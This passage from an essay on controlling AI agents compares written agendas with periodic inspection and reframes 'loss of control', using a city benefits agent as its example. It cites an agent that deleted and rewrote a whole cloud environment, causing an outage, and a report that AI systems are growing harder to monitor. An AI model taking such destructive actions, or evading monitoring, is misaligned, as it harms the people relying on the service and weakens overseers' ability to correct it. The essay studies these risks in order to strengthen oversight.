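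A more serious worry is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. An organisation might write an impressive agenda, inspect every Friday and change nothing. Baum and colleagues admit that their approach can't prevent this, but think it makes the pretence easier to spot. An agenda without reasons is a warning sign, and so are inspections in which nobody looks for patterns across cases. The principal also remains answerable whether or not she completed the paperwork. However, outsiders can notice these signs only if they can see the agenda and the records, which an organisation that is pretending has good reason to keep private.

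### Losing control without an AI takeover

In debates about AI, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In December 2025, an agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an entire environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. People who relied on the service could not do what they wanted, even though the agent had not taken over anything.

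On this account, control requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them;
- a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the different parts of a system.

Periodic inspection leaves gaps in a person's capacity for control. Chin and colleagues describe a security guard who sees an entrance only once every three minutes, which leaves an intruder about two and a half minutes to break in. A research leader who inspects her agent's work on Fridays lets it take about 1,600 actions between inspections. Limits set beforehand can make such a gap less dangerous. If the agent can send each manuscript to at most two people between inspections, she may find up to two unwanted disclosures of a manuscript on Friday.

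Chin and colleagues also argue that we must always ask *who* is in control, and at what level. The research leader may control her diary perfectly while losing control over how she treats her students. The students may lose control over their own supervision even if she gets everything she wants. This supports the demand for a stated purpose, because nobody can tell whether control has been lost without knowing whose goal is at stake. But it does not show which goals should prevail, since a student's wish for a person to consider their request and the leader's wish never to read it both count as goals on this definition.

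### Which purposes can control in advance serve?

Suppose the benefits office replaces its program with an agent that reads claims, requests documents, contacts employers and decides whom to pay. Nobody can approve every step, so the city writes an agenda.

**Safety and precision** can benefit most. The city can prevent the agent from stopping any payment without approval, or make it pause if refusals suddenly double. Such limits apply to every claim, and fatigue doesn't weaken them as it can an investigator's checks. But Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a trial, so the city would still have to compare errors with and without the agenda. Inspection may also become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports this trend in frontier models. That is a reason to rely more on limits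 the agent cannot get around and less on its account of what it did.

**Responsibility and accountability** also fare fairly well, because whoever writes the agenda has a real opportunity to prevent harm, much more than a caseworker who signs off on hundreds of steps. But the theory covers only one person in charge of one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work to cover several people who share the oversight, agents that negotiate with one another, or a principal that is an institution, such as a benefits office, an army or a hospital.

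An employee may also have to write an agenda around policies her employer dictates. If she alone must answer for the results, she is in a milder version of the moral crumple zone, because she receives complaints about rules she did not choose. The employer should answer for those rules.

**Morality and dignity** are harder to secure in advance. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* describes a job seeker whom a hiring algorithm has mischaracterised and who wants someone to give them "dignified consideration". An agenda cannot provide this, because its author writes it before anyone has applied and can only consider kinds of applicants. The same problem arose with the operator who draws a box around a weapon's targets. Instructions to be considerate may make the agent's letters kinder, but they do not mean that a person has considered the applicant.

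The city can write into the agenda that every proposed refusal goes to an official, who hears the claimant before deciding. The official's decision protects the claimant's dignity, and the agenda only ensures that the official makes it. Even this may not be enough if the agent has chosen which documents to request and written the summary the official reads, so the official should be able to look at the original file and ask the claimant what is missing. Few people would demand this much for a declined meeting, but more might if the student had written that they were thinking of dropping out.

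Control in advance helps more with democratic engagement than with consent. It may give the public more say than they have now, because the council can debate and amend a written agenda before the agent handles any claims, and a written agenda is much easier to debate than officials' habits.

Challenging an individual decision is more difficult. Baum and colleagues say people need recognised standing and resources to object, and that their own approach supplies neither. People also need to know there is something to challenge. Each student in the research group receives one polite refusal with a true explanation, and only someone with all the records can see that students are losing out. The leader could share the refusal rates with a student representative, and the city could publish its own rates for different groups of claimants. None of this would satisfy those who think only someone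 who could face the same judgment should judge a citizen, because the agent would still be deciding the cases.

**Institutional stability** depends on whether the inspections lead to changes. The city could publish the agenda, the number of cases its inspectors read and the changes they made. Since Baum and colleagues expect an agenda to need repeated revision, a year without changes would suggest that the inspectors were not checking carefully. Publishing this might reduce trust at first, because residents would learn that nobody reads most claims. If residents find that unacceptable for refused claims, the city should have someone read them. This will cost more than adding an official's name to the refusal letter.
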